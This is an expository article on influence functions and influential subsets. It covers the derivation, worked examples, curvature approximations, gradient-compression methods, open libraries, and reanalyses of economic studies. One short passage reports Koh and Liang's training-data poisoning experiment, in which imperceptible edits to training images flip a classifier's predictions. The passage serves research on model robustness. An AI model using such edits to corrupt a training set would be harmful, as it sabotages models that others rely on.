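# Influence functions and influential subsets: explaining a prediction by the training examples or input parts behind it

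## Explaining a prediction by a subset

A trained machine learning model turns an input into an output, such as a label for a photograph, a sentiment for a film review, or a yes or no on a loan application. One way to explain a single output is to identify the training examples that produced it, or the parts of the input that did, such as words, pixels or regions of an image.

In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) trace a classifier's prediction to a training example. The classifier labelled a favourable film review as negative, and they found that deleting one hostile review with some of the same vocabulary from the training data would have reversed the label. They suggest that people could use such findings to contest automatic decisions. For example, a student given a poor grade by a machine might show that the grade depended on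 a few mislabelled essays. Other explanations identify words in the input instead. In an example from *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), "tastes" and "good" are together enough for the prediction, and so are "tastes" and "refreshing".

Separate research communities developed the two kinds of explanation, but Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that the methods share their techniques and differ mainly in what they vary. We can therefore use one term, *element*, for each candidate explanation, whether it is a training example or a part of an input.

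### Taking elements away

To find out what an element contributed, researchers remove it and see what changes. To remove a training example, they rerun the training procedure on the remaining data and give the new model the same test input. To remove an input part, they mask it: without changing the model, they replace the part with a *mask value*, such as the feature's average, a blur or a sampled value, and run the model again. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) points out that most models need a value in every input slot. Researchers disagree about which mask value to use.

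Masking takes one run of the model per subset. Retraining repeats the whole training process, and because training involves chance, two runs on the same data can give different models. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, list both the computation and the randomness among the obstacles to testing attribution methods on large generative models. Masking and retraining overlap somewhat. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, collected 26 methods that remove input features, and several of them do so by training a separate model without the feature.

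The *target function* is the number being explained, such as the probability of a class, the logit margin (the model's raw score for one class minus its score for the rival classes), or the loss on one test input. The *removal effect* of a subset is the change in the target function when that subset is removed.

### Loss, gradient and Hessian

A *loss* is a number that is small when the model's output for an example is close to the right answer and large when it is far off. A common choice for classifiers is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to minimize the average loss over the training examples.

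The *gradient* of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, that give the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Where the average loss is lowest, its slopes are all zero. The losses on individual examples still have slopes there, but these cancel out. If one example is removed, the remaining slopes generally no longer cancel, so the lowest point moves.

The lowest point of the loss hardly moves if the loss curves sharply around it, but can move a long way if the loss is nearly flat there. The *Hessian* records this curvature. It is a square table of second derivatives, which give how fast each slope changes as each parameter changes. The influence function combines the gradients and the Hessian into an *influence score*, a first-order estimate of one training example's removal effect that needs no retraining.

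### Three questions about one prediction

Removing elements one at a time shows only a small part of how the target function depends on them. A *set function* v gives the target function's value for every subset S of elements that could remain. Ten elements have 1,024 subsets and twenty have more than a million, so no person could read the whole set function, and for most models no computer could compute it. An explanation therefore has to condense it. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) distinguishes methods that give each element a score from methods that choose a subset.

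One can put three questions to a set function.

An explanation can score each element by how much it matters to the prediction. The simplest score is the effect of removing only that element. Shapley values are more elaborate and average an element's contribution over all the subsets it could join.

A *sufficient subset* is a part of the input that preserves the model's decision when the rest is masked. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) defines this with a threshold τ. The model decides for a class when its output reaches τ, and a subset is sufficient if the output still reaches τ on that subset alone. The whole input is always sufficient, as *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring* (2025) observes, so methods look for small subsets. A sufficient subset is *minimal* if nothing can be removed from it without losing the decision, and *smallest*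 if no other sufficient subset has fewer elements. A minimal subset need not be a smallest one.

A *flipping set* is a subset whose removal changes the decision. Yang and colleagues look for such a set among training examples. They note a natural counterpart for inputs, which is the smallest set of features that changes the prediction when set to uninformative values.

Different explanation methods can give quite different answers. According to *The Struggles of Feature-Based Explanations* (2020), the correct explanation under Shapley values differs from the one under minimal sufficient subsets, even for trivial models.

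### An example with three elements

Let the elements be a, b and c. The target function has the value 0.9 whenever c remains, 0.8 when c is gone but a and b both remain, and 0 otherwise. The decision is "yes" when the value reaches the threshold of 0.7. It may help to picture a lock that opens either to a master key, c, or to two ordinary keys, a and b, turned together. These are all eight values:

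| Elements that remain (S) | Elements taken away | v(S) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | a, b, c | 0 | no |
| a | b, c | 0 | no |
| b | a, c | 0 | no |
| c | a, b | 0.9 | yes |
| a, b | c | 0.8 | yes |
| a, c | b | 0.9 | yes |
| b, c | a | 0.9 | yes |
| a, b, c | none | 0.9 | yes |

The minimal sufficient subsets are {c} and {a, b}, and {c} is the smallest. The minimal flipping sets are {a, c} and {b, c}, since removing either set leaves a single ordinary key. Removing only a or only b leaves the value at 0.9, and removing only c lowers it to 0.8, so no single removal flips the decision.

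Testing the elements one at a time therefore gives effects of 0 for a, 0 for b and a drop of 0.1 for the third element. These results make a and b look irrelevant and the decision look very hard to change, even though a and b together can be enough to support the decision, and removing the right two elements lowers the value to 0.

*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) also uses the logical form of this example, "(x1 and x2) or x3", as its running example. The explanation depends on the input as well as the rule. In the paper's input, x1 is on and the other two are off, so the answer is "no". The only minimal sufficient subset is then {x2, x3}, and switching on either of the two reverses the answer.

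To flip the decision, one has to remove at least one element from every sufficient subset. In the example, a flipping set must include c, because {c} is sufficient, and also a or b, because {a, b} is sufficient. A set that shares an element with every member of some collection is a *hitting set* of that collection. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) proved in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* that the minimal sufficient subsets and the minimal flipping sets are minimal hitting sets of each other. An element therefore belongs to some minimal set of one kind exactly when it belongs to some minimal set of the other, as *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states for input features. In the example, a belongs to the sufficient subset {a, b} and to the flipping set {a, c}, although its own removal effect is zero.

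The proof uses stricter definitions than masking does. A set of feature values is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. Its counterpart is a set of features for which at least one change of values alters the prediction. Under these definitions, a sufficient subset stays sufficient when it gains elements, because fixing more features only leaves fewer cases to check. This is not guaranteed when masking uses a fixed value. Uncovering one more word, such as "not", can change a decision that the smaller subset supported, and then the hitting-set relation can fail. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) calls a sufficient subset "super sufficient" if every larger subset containing it is also sufficient. Every sufficient subset in the table above is super sufficient.

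### Gains, interactions and greedy selection

The *marginal gain* of an element is the rise in the set function v when the element joins a subset S, that is, v(S with the element) − v(S). It depends on which elements S already contains. Element b adds nothing to the empty set, 0.8 to {a}, and nothing to {a, c}. Element c adds 0.9 to the empty set but only 0.1 to {a, b}. The removal effect of a single element equals, apart from its sign, its marginal gain when it joins all the others.

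An *interaction* between two elements is how much the presence of one changes the gain of the other. When c is absent, the gain of b is 0.8 higher with a than without it, so a and b complement each other. When b is present, the gain of a is 0.8 without c and 0 with c, so the interaction between a and c is −0.8 and they substitute for each other.

A set function is *additive* when its elements don't interact, so the effect of a group equals the sum of its members' separate effects. If the empty set has value 0, the value of such a function is the sum of fixed weights, one for each element that remains; *Learning with Submodular Functions* (2011) gives the proof. For an additive function, one list of weights would answer all three questions, because the elements with the largest weights would make up both a smallest sufficient subset and a smallest flipping set. The example is far from additive.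 Removing a has no effect and removing c lowers the value by 0.1, but removing both lowers it by 0.9. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that the common searches for influential training sets assume additivity when they sum individual influence scores.

In a *submodular* function, an element's gain never grows as the set it joins grows. As *How Do You Want Your Greedy* (2020) defines it, if A is contained in B and u lies outside B, then u adds at least as much to A as to B. Additive functions are the limiting case in which the two gains are always equal. Joint entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in a set of random variables, is a standard submodular function, and *Submodularity In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) connects this property with the fact that further conditioning reduces entropy. In the example, c behaves this way,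 since its gain falls from 0.9 to 0.1, but b does not, since its gain rises from 0 to 0.8 once a is present.

These properties matter because searching all the subsets is rarely feasible. The usual substitute is *greedy selection*, which picks the element that currently looks best and never revises the choice. *One-pass greedy selection* scores every element once against the full set and takes the highest scores. *Adaptive greedy selection* rescores the remaining elements after each choice, which takes more computation. In the example, a one-pass search for a flipping set uses only the drops 0, 0 and 0.1. If it sums them, it predicts that the value would still be 0.8 with every element removed, so it never predicts a flip. An adaptive search removes c, rescores the rest, and finds that removing a (or b) now lowers the value by 0.8.

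Greedy selection has a guarantee in one well-studied case, where the search builds a subset of limited size by always adding the element with the largest gain, and the function is submodular, equals 0 at the empty set and never falls when an element is added. *Submodularity in Action* (2020) reports that the result then reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible value, about 63 per cent, and that no efficient method can guarantee more under standard assumptions about computation. It is doubtful how much of this applies to trained models. Carter and colleagues call submodularity an inappropriate assumption for functions learned from data, and the pair a and b shows how a search that builds upwards can fail without it. If c is unavailable, neither a nor b adds anything by itself, so a rule that stops when no element brings a gain would select nothing.

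Five approaches work within these limits. Influence functions score each training example by estimating the effect of retraining without it. Searches for influential training sets build on such scores to find examples whose joint removal changes or flips a prediction. Methods for finding sufficient input subsets remove parts of an input one at a time until a small subset remains that still supports the decision. Mask and region methods select areas of an image and keep them small with penalties or a fixed size limit. Sparse models of random subsets fit a weighted sum, with most weights zero, to the target function's values on many random selections of elements.

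## Influence functions: scoring training examples one at a time

Measuring the removal effect of every example in a training set of 50,000 would require training 50,000 more models. An influence function estimates these effects from the gradients and Hessian of the existing model, and it works for any differentiable target function. Deng and colleagues list common targets, including the negative log-likelihood of a text for language models and the noise-prediction loss for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. Some behaviours, such as whether a chatbot's answer sounds hostile, have no obvious gradient. For these, *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) describes a workaround in which another language model grades several answers and a formula from reinforcement learning turns the grades into a differentiable loss.

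*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) traces influence functions to Hampel's 1974 work in robust statistics, which studies how far a few odd observations can throw off an estimate. Cook (1977) and others used similar ideas to check fitted regression models, by calculating how much the fit would change without a given data point. Their data sets were tiny by present standards. Cook and Weisberg (1980), for example, used one with 24 data points and a model with 10 parameters. Koh and Liang (2017) brought the method to neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The formula was already a classic result, and much of their contribution was computing it for larger models and testing whether it still worked.

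### Deriving the score

Write θ for the parameters, L(z, θ) for the loss on an example z, and R(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples. Let θ̂ be the parameters at which R is lowest. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, and let θ̂(ε) be the parameters that minimize

R(θ) + ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training. Each example has a weight of 1/n in R, so setting ε = −1/n removes z by cancelling its weight. Because ε can vary continuously between these values, we can use calculus to find how the minimum moves as ε changes.

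At a minimum all the slopes are zero, so for every ε

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0,

where ∇ stands for the gradient. Differentiate this with respect to ε. The left-hand term gives the Hessian H of the average loss, multiplied by the rate at which the parameters move. The other term gives the gradient on z, plus a piece that still has ε as a factor. At ε = 0 that piece vanishes, which leaves

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, and so dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

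H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix that undoes multiplication by H. Multiplying the rate by −1/n gives the estimated shift in the parameters when z is gone, (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂). By the chain rule, a target function f then changes by its own gradient times that shift:

influence score of z = (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂).

The raised T indicates an inner product, which multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The gradient on z measures how sensitive the example's loss is to each parameter. H⁻¹ converts these sensitivities into parameter changes, which are larger in directions where the average loss is flatter. The gradient of f converts the parameter changes into a change in the target.

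Koh and Liang checked what each factor contributes, using a logistic regression (a linear classifier that outputs probabilities) trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out H⁻¹, every training image of the same digit as the test image seemed to help the prediction, because pixel values are never negative. When they included H⁻¹, many of these images turned out to be harmful. When they left out the training loss, they overestimated the influence of many examples that the model already fitted well. Examples with a high loss have large gradients and so tend to get large scores. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), whom Deng and colleagues cite, regard this as a defect, because examples the model predicts confidently rank as uninfluential.

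The score has the same sign as the effect of removing the example. If the target is the loss on a test input, a positive score marks a helpful example, because the loss would rise without it. Koh and Liang instead report the effect of adding weight to an example, so helpful examples have negative scores. They also omit the factor 1/n. Grosse and colleagues also consider adding an example, but their target is a log-probability, which rises when the loss falls, so helpful examples have positive scores. Anyone comparing scores from different papers has to check both the target and whether the example's weight is increased or reduced.

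The derivation requires the parameters to be at a true minimum of the average loss, where the slopes are zero, and H to have an inverse. Koh and Liang ensure both by assuming that R is twice differentiable and strictly convex, so that it is shaped like a bowl with one lowest point and no flat directions. Logistic regression with a small penalty on large weights meets these conditions. Neural networks usually violate them, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) point out in *Under the Influence*.

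### The mean of four numbers

Even when every assumption holds, the score is an approximation. Suppose the training data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the model has a single parameter θ, fitted by minimizing the average of ½(x − θ)². The best θ is the mean, 4. The gradient of the loss on an example x is θ − x, and the Hessian is 1. If the target is θ itself, the influence score of 10, which estimates how much θ would change if 10 were removed, is ¼ × (4 − 10) = −1.5. The actual change is −2, because the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

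| Number removed | New mean | Actual change | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 4.67 | +0.67 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 4.33 | +0.33 | +0.25 |
| 10 | 2 | −2 | −1.5 |

The gap comes from the part of the derivative that vanished at ε = 0. With weight ε added to the number 10, the exact minimum is at (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε). The influence function approximates this curve by its tangent at ε = 0, which has a slope of 6, so the predicted change from removing 10 is 6 × (−¼) = −1.5. The curve bends away from the tangent because the number 10 both raises the best θ and adds to the curvature of the average loss, which limits how far θ moves. Without it, the curvature is ¾, but the influence function still divides by 1. Dividing −1.5 by ¾ gives the correct change, −2.

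The estimate is also off when a second 10 is added. The mean rises to 5.2, a change of +1.2, but the influence function predicts +1.5. As Grosse and colleagues note, the influence function predicts changes of equal size and opposite sign for adding and removing an example, but the actual changes differ in size.

The one-step Newton approximation includes the missing correction, and *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) gives the version for logistic regression. The approximation divides the influence score by one minus the example's own share of the curvature. Here each number's share is ¼, and dividing by ¾ makes the estimates exact. With a thousand numbers, the share would be a thousandth and the correction would hardly matter. All four scores in the table are too small by the same factor, so they still rank the numbers correctly. In regression, the share, called leverage, differs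 between examples, so uncorrected scores can also rank them wrongly.

### What Koh and Liang found

Koh and Liang checked their scores by retraining. They trained a logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits, picked a test image that it misclassified, and took the 500 training images with the largest scores. They then retrained the model without each of these images, one at a time. The predicted and actual changes in the loss on the test image matched closely.

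They then tried a small convolutional network, a type of neural network designed for images. It had not reached a minimum after 500,000 training steps, and its Hessian was not positive definite, so the theory no longer applied. For the 100 most influential images, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86. This was an easy test, because the network had only 2,616 parameters and retraining started from the trained parameters and ran for another 30,000 steps, so the new model had little chance to end up very different.

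A support vector machine, a classifier whose loss has a sharp corner, violated the assumptions in another way. Second derivatives don't show how close an example is to the corner, so the scores were much too large. Koh and Liang replaced the corner with a smooth curve when computing the scores, without changing the trained model, and the correlation between the scores and the results of retraining rose to 0.95.

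They showed that such scores can help explain a model's errors. From a data set of 20,000 diabetic patients, they removed 20 children who had not been readmitted to hospital, leaving four children, three of whom had been readmitted. The model trained on this data made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. For one such error, the four children in the training data had scores 30 to 40 times as large as those of the next most influential patients. This pattern was not apparent from the model's weights, since 14 of its 127 features had a larger coefficient than the feature marking a patient as a child.

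In a second experiment, they flipped the labels of a tenth of the emails in a spam data set, then used influence scores to decide which emails a person should check first. This repaired the data faster than starting with the emails that had the highest training loss.

The same mathematics covers edits to an example. The estimated effect of shifting weight from an example to an altered copy is the difference between their two scores, and an attacker can use this to find the small edit that would do the most damage. Koh and Liang tested this on a classifier of dogs and fish. For each of 591 test images, they tried to reverse the prediction by changing one of the 1,800 training images in a way invisible to the eye, and they succeeded for 335. When they edited ten training images per test image, they succeeded for all but one. The classifier was a large image network, but they retrained only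 its top layer, which made it a logistic regression on fixed features.

### Flat directions and damping

A network with more parameters than its data can determine has many sets of parameters that fit equally well. The average loss is then flat in some directions, so the Hessian has no inverse. Developers also tend to stop training early, when the loss may still curve downwards in some directions. In those directions, the formula would predict that the parameters move the wrong way.

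Koh and Liang address this problem with *damping*. They add a small positive number λ to each entry on the Hessian's diagonal and invert H + λI, where I is the identity matrix. This raises the curvature in every direction by λ. Suppose the curvature is 10 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and λ is 0.1. In the steep direction, the multiplier that turns a pull into movement drops only from 0.1 to 0.099. In the flat direction, it drops from 100 to about 9. Damping therefore barely affects the directions that the data determine well, but greatly reduces movement in those where a tiny pull would otherwise cause an enormous shift.

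Damping also acts as a regulariser. Adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared distance from the trained parameters gives the damped formula, which therefore describes a model that fits the changed data while staying close to those parameters. When the estimate can be computed reliably without damping, the penalty only adds error. In the mean example, a damping of 0.1 would move the estimate for the number 10 from −1.5 to about −1.36, further from the true −2.

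There is no obvious way to choose λ without results from retraining to tune it against. Deng and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Zhang (2022) in which too small a value made the estimates much less accurate. Grosse and colleagues set each layer's λ to a tenth of that layer's average curvature.

Most recent methods also replace the Hessian itself. The *Gauss-Newton* matrix is what the Hessian would be if the network's outputs changed linearly with the parameters, so that all the curvature came from applying the loss to those outputs. It has no negative eigenvalues, so adding any positive damping makes it invertible. For the usual language models it equals the *Fisher information matrix*, which can be estimated by drawing labels from the model's own predictions and averaging the outer product of each resulting gradient with itself. Some methods save computation by using the actual training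 labels instead, which gives the *empirical Fisher*. Grosse and colleagues warn that it has less favourable properties.

These repairs change what the score estimates. Grosse and colleagues adopt an account by Bae and colleagues (2022), in which the damped score approximates the *proximal Bregman response function*. This function describes how the parameters would shift if one changed the weight of a single example while penalizing any departure from the network's current parameters and from its current outputs on the training data. It makes sense for a partly trained network with flat directions, but it does not describe a model retrained from scratch without the example. Experiments must test how well the scores still predict the effect of such retraining in deep networks.

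### Working without the full Hessian

The Hessian of a model with p parameters has p² entries, and inverting it takes on the order of p³ operations. With a billion parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. All practical methods therefore avoid constructing the full matrix.

The product H⁻¹∇f doesn't depend on the training example, so one can compute it first, once for each target, and then take its inner product with the gradient on every training example. One can find H⁻¹v for a given vector v without forming H, because multiplying the Hessian on one example by any vector takes about as much computation as computing a gradient.

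Conjugate gradients, a standard method for solving linear equations, uses only such products. In principle it needs as many rounds as there are parameters, but far fewer give a good approximation. Each round passes through the whole training set, which is slow when the set is large. Koh and Liang preferred a method now usually called LiSSA, which uses one randomly chosen example or small batch at a time. It starts with r = v and repeatedly replaces r with v + (I − H)r.

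With a single parameter, a curvature of 0.5 and v = 1, this gives 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and so on towards 2, which is 1/0.5. If the curvature is 0.001, the process needs about 4,600 steps to get within one per cent of its limit of 1,000. Flat directions are therefore slow to compute as well as unstable, and damping speeds up the process by removing the flattest ones.

On their digit data, Koh and Liang got accurate scores from ten runs of 5,000 steps, fewer steps in total than there were training images. According to Grosse and colleagues, LiSSA often needs thousands of steps in larger networks, and each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient. The user also has to scale the loss so that the process converges, and repeat the whole calculation for every new target. The advantage of LiSSA is that it makes no assumption about the structure of the Hessian.

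### Kronecker factors: K-FAC and EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues wanted to study many outputs of language models with up to 52 billion parameters, while earlier work had applied influence functions to models with at most 300 million. Running LiSSA for each output would have been too slow, so they fitted a compact approximation of the Gauss-Newton matrix once per model and reused it for every output.

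The approximation uses the structure of a network layer. A layer with M inputs and P outputs has M × P weights. For a single example, the gradient for the weight between one input and one output is the input's value multiplied by the slope of the loss at that output. *K-FAC* (Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) builds on this fact, but ignores interactions between layers and treats the input values as statistically independent of the output slopes. The curvature of a layer then splits into two small matrices, an M × M matrix for the inputs and a P × P matrix for the slopes, which can be inverted separately. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix would have 10¹² entries, while the two smaller matrices have a million each.

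*EK-FAC* adds an eigenvalue correction to K-FAC. The eigenvectors of a curvature matrix are directions, and each one's eigenvalue is the curvature along it. EK-FAC keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the curvature along each from actual gradients, whereas K-FAC multiplies one eigenvalue from each factor. There are only M × P of these values, as many as the layer has weights, and damping just adds λ to each.

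The correction matters for text because a passage's gradient is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), which are not independent. It requires another pass through the data and may not help. Sindlinger and colleagues used plain K-FAC because, in their experience, the correction didn't clearly improve the results.

EK-FAC needs a lot of memory. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, its stored matrices take up M/P + P/M + 1 times the space of the layer's weights. That is three times for a square layer and more than five times for a layer with four times as many outputs as inputs. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues split the matrices further into blocks. They also scored only the fully connected layers and treated the attention layers, which pass information between tokens, as fixed. These choices could hide some patterns of influence. However, ignoring the interactions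 between layers makes it possible to divide each score into a part for every layer.

To check the approximation, they directly solved the local optimization problem that defines the proximal Bregman response function, on small networks and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC's estimates agreed with these solutions about as well as LiSSA's did, and took far less time to compute when there were several targets. Both methods were more accurate than a plain inner product of gradients, which replaces the curvature matrix with the identity. They did not retrain models in any of these tests, which would have taken too much compute at this size.

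Once the inverse could be computed efficiently, the bottleneck was computing gradients on the training examples. Doing this for a whole pretraining corpus takes as much compute as pretraining the model, and a naive search would repeat it for every target. At first Grosse and colleagues kept only the 10,000 passages that shared the most distinctive words with the target, but this filter discards passages related only in meaning. They then computed each training gradient once and compared it with many targets at the same time. To fit hundreds of targets in memory, they compressed each target's preconditioned gradient (its gradient multiplied by the inverse curvature) to a rank-32 matrix, which had a negligible effect on the scores. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the corpus.

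### Shorter gradients: TRAK, LoGra and TrackStar

Another way to reduce computation is to shorten the gradients. Multiplying every gradient by the same suitable random matrix shortens it while roughly preserving the inner products between gradients. Influence scores are built from inner products, so they can be computed approximately from a few thousand numbers per example instead of the billions in the full gradient.

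Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, combines this with the formula for logistic regression. Near its trained parameters, a network behaves approximately like a linear model whose inputs are the gradients of the network's output. TRAK shortens these gradients by random projection and scores the training examples as if the network were a logistic regression on the shortened gradients. The matrix it inverts then has only one row for each number in a shortened gradient.

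Park and colleagues judge methods by the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS). They retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data and predict each retrained model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in its subset, which assumes that the examples' effects are additive. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs. They report that TRAK matched a method requiring thousands of retrained models while running 100 to 1,000 times faster. TRAK used a handful of trained models to do this, whereas the classical influence function uses one, so TRAK requires some of the retraining that the classical method avoids.

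TRAK's projection matrix can itself be very large. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so shortening its gradient to 4,096 numbers with a dense random matrix takes some 69 billion entries. LoGra, the method of *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (2024), avoids this by using the same structure that K-FAC relies on. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains that LoGra shortens the layer's inputs with one small random matrix and the slopes at its outputs with another, then combines the results, so it never has to write out the full gradient. If each matrix reduces 4,096 numbers to 64, the combined result also has 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers, but the two matrices together have only about half a million entries.

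The method is limited to a projection that treats inputs and slopes separately, and it works only for layers whose gradients split this way. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* claims accuracy competitive with methods that need more computing resources, for models with billions of parameters.

TrackStar, which *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) applies to language models, adds normalization. It proceeds in four steps:

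1. It rescales each entry of a gradient using statistics from the optimizer Adam, a common training algorithm that keeps a running average of squared gradients for each parameter.
2. It shortens the gradient by random projection.
3. It corrects for curvature with a matrix estimated from the shortened gradients of both the training examples and the target texts.
4. It scales every gradient to length one, so that the score is the cosine of the angle between two gradients.

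The computation required grows only linearly with model and dataset size. The paper covers models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages, and it compares each target with every candidate passage, without first filtering for shared words.

Sindlinger and colleagues, who normalize their scores in the same way, explain that the last step keeps a few examples with huge gradients from dominating every ranking. But it also discards information about how much each example matters. In the mean example, the gradients for 1, 2, 3 and 10 are 3, 2, 1 and −6. Scaled to length one, they become 1, 1, 1 and −1, which no longer shows that the number 10 matters most. Real gradients have many entries, so their directions still contain a lot of information. However, the normalized score no longer estimates how far the target would move, so it is better suited to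 ranking examples than to predicting the size of a removal effect.

To estimate how much accuracy is lost through compression, Quirke and colleagues compared EK-FAC using full gradients with TrackStar, which compresses them. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on subsets of the data, and computed the LDS for 50 test passages. EK-FAC averaged 0.26 and TrackStar 0.18. Compression may not account for the whole difference, because TrackStar also handles curvature and normalization differently.

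### Open libraries

Researchers no longer have to implement these methods themselves. Kronfluence implements K-FAC and EK-FAC, and LogIX implements LoGra's projected gradients. Bergson, a library by Quirke and colleagues, offers K-FAC, EK-FAC, what they describe as the first open implementation of TrackStar, and methods that follow the whole course of training. A user can store compressed gradients on disk and reuse them for later queries, or stream through the training data once and keep only the scores, which needs little storage and no compression.

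Liu and colleagues' dattri-LLM collects gradients while an existing training program runs, without changes to its code. It can store a layer's inputs and output slopes separately or multiply them together into the full gradient, and it picks whichever takes less computation. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, storing them separately takes less space when a passage has fewer than 2,048 tokens. In the developers' tests, the library ran on average 3.2 times as fast as the quickest competitor and handled models of up to 110 billion parameters on four graphics processors.

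Each speed test scored only 512 training passages, a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus. dattri-LLM was faster than Bergson and Kronfluence on K-FAC and EK-FAC partly because it compressed its curvature matrices, while the other two kept theirs at full size. With equal compression and batch size, it was still 3.8 times as fast as LogIX on average.

Quirke and colleagues advise users to follow the training run as closely as their budget allows, and to fall back on influence functions, which use only the final model, when they have many targets to explain or lack the intermediate checkpoints. Developers of open models such as Llama and Qwen publish only the final parameters, so only single-checkpoint methods can be used to study the pretraining of these models.

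## Finding training examples that change a prediction together

Few predictions depend on a single training example. The sets of training examples that Yang and colleagues found to flip their text classifiers' predictions contained more than a hundred examples on average. Individual scores can also miss the effect of a group, for instance when the training data contain two copies of the same review. Hu and colleagues therefore argue that scoring examples one at a time is often not enough, and give the example of a model whose bias comes from the data on a whole demographic group. On this view, an explanation should name a group of examples that would change the prediction if they were removed together.

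### The most influential subset

Hu and colleagues state the task as an optimization problem. Let θ̂ be the parameters trained on all n examples, θ̂₋S the parameters trained without the subset S, and φ the target function. Given a budget k much smaller than n, find the subset S of at most k examples that maximizes

φ(θ̂₋S) − φ(θ̂).

This is the removal effect of S. Reversing the sign of φ changes the search from the largest rise to the largest fall. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) sets the budget as a share α of the data, such as one per cent, and calls the best subset the Most Influential Set.

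There are far too many subsets to try them all. Broderick and colleagues give the example of choosing four observations from a data set of 400. There are about a billion ways to do this, so repeating a one-second analysis for each would take over 33 years. Even at a millionth of a second per subset, checking every choice of 10 observations from 100 would take roughly 200 days, according to *Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026), and every choice of 11 would take four and a half years.

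Hu and colleagues cite a proof by Price and colleagues (2022) that a variant of this problem is NP-hard even for linear regression, so computer scientists don't expect any algorithm to solve every case of that variant in a reasonable time. In the variant, the target function depends on which examples are removed, so the proof doesn't show that the version above is NP-hard. At least one special case, described below, is easy to solve, but for most models researchers rely on greedy selection instead of enumeration.

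### One-pass selection by summed influence

Broderick and colleagues wanted to know whether a handful of observations could overturn the conclusion of an economic study. Their method, which they released as a software package called ZAMinfluence, needs only one fitted model:

1. Fit the model to all the data.
2. Compute each observation's influence score for the target, with the sign chosen so that a positive score means removal pushes the target in the wanted direction.
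3. Sort the observations by score.
4. Take them from the top until the budget runs out or no positive score remains.
5. Add up the scores of the chosen observations to predict their joint effect.
6. Refit the model once without them.

The sum in step 5 assumes that the effects of removing individual observations add up. Step 6 does not depend on this assumption because it refits the model without those observations. The resulting change is a lower bound on the largest change that removing this many observations can cause.

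One way to find how few observations would reverse a conclusion is to keep selecting observations until the predicted change is large enough. The reversal can be a change in the sign of an effect, a change in its statistical significance, or a significant effect with the opposite sign. For significance to change, the end of the confidence interval nearest zero has to cross zero.

### Reversing published economic results

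Broderick and colleagues reanalysed a randomized trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households) in Mexico, with 16,561 households. The estimated effect of access to loans on household profit was −4.55 dollars per fortnight, with a standard error of 5.88. They removed one household whose score was large enough to predict a change of sign, refitted the regression, and got +0.40. When they removed 15 households, less than 0.1 per cent of the sample, the estimate became +7.03 with a standard error of 2.55, which is a statistically significant benefit.

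The method also overturned results that looked more secure than the original estimate, which was not significant. In a study of Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, most of the estimated health benefits had p-values well below 0.01. Removing about half a per cent of the respondents, around 100 people, changed the sign of most of these estimates. Removing 275 people, or 1.2 per cent, reversed even the most robust one, which was about five standard errors from zero.

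Other results were more robust. In a Mexican cash-transfer programme, reversing the sign of the effect on poor households' consumption in the last period required removing 697 observations, 6.6 per cent of the sample. But removing only three observations made the effect on their better-off neighbours statistically insignificant, even though the original researchers had already discarded extreme consumption values for that group.

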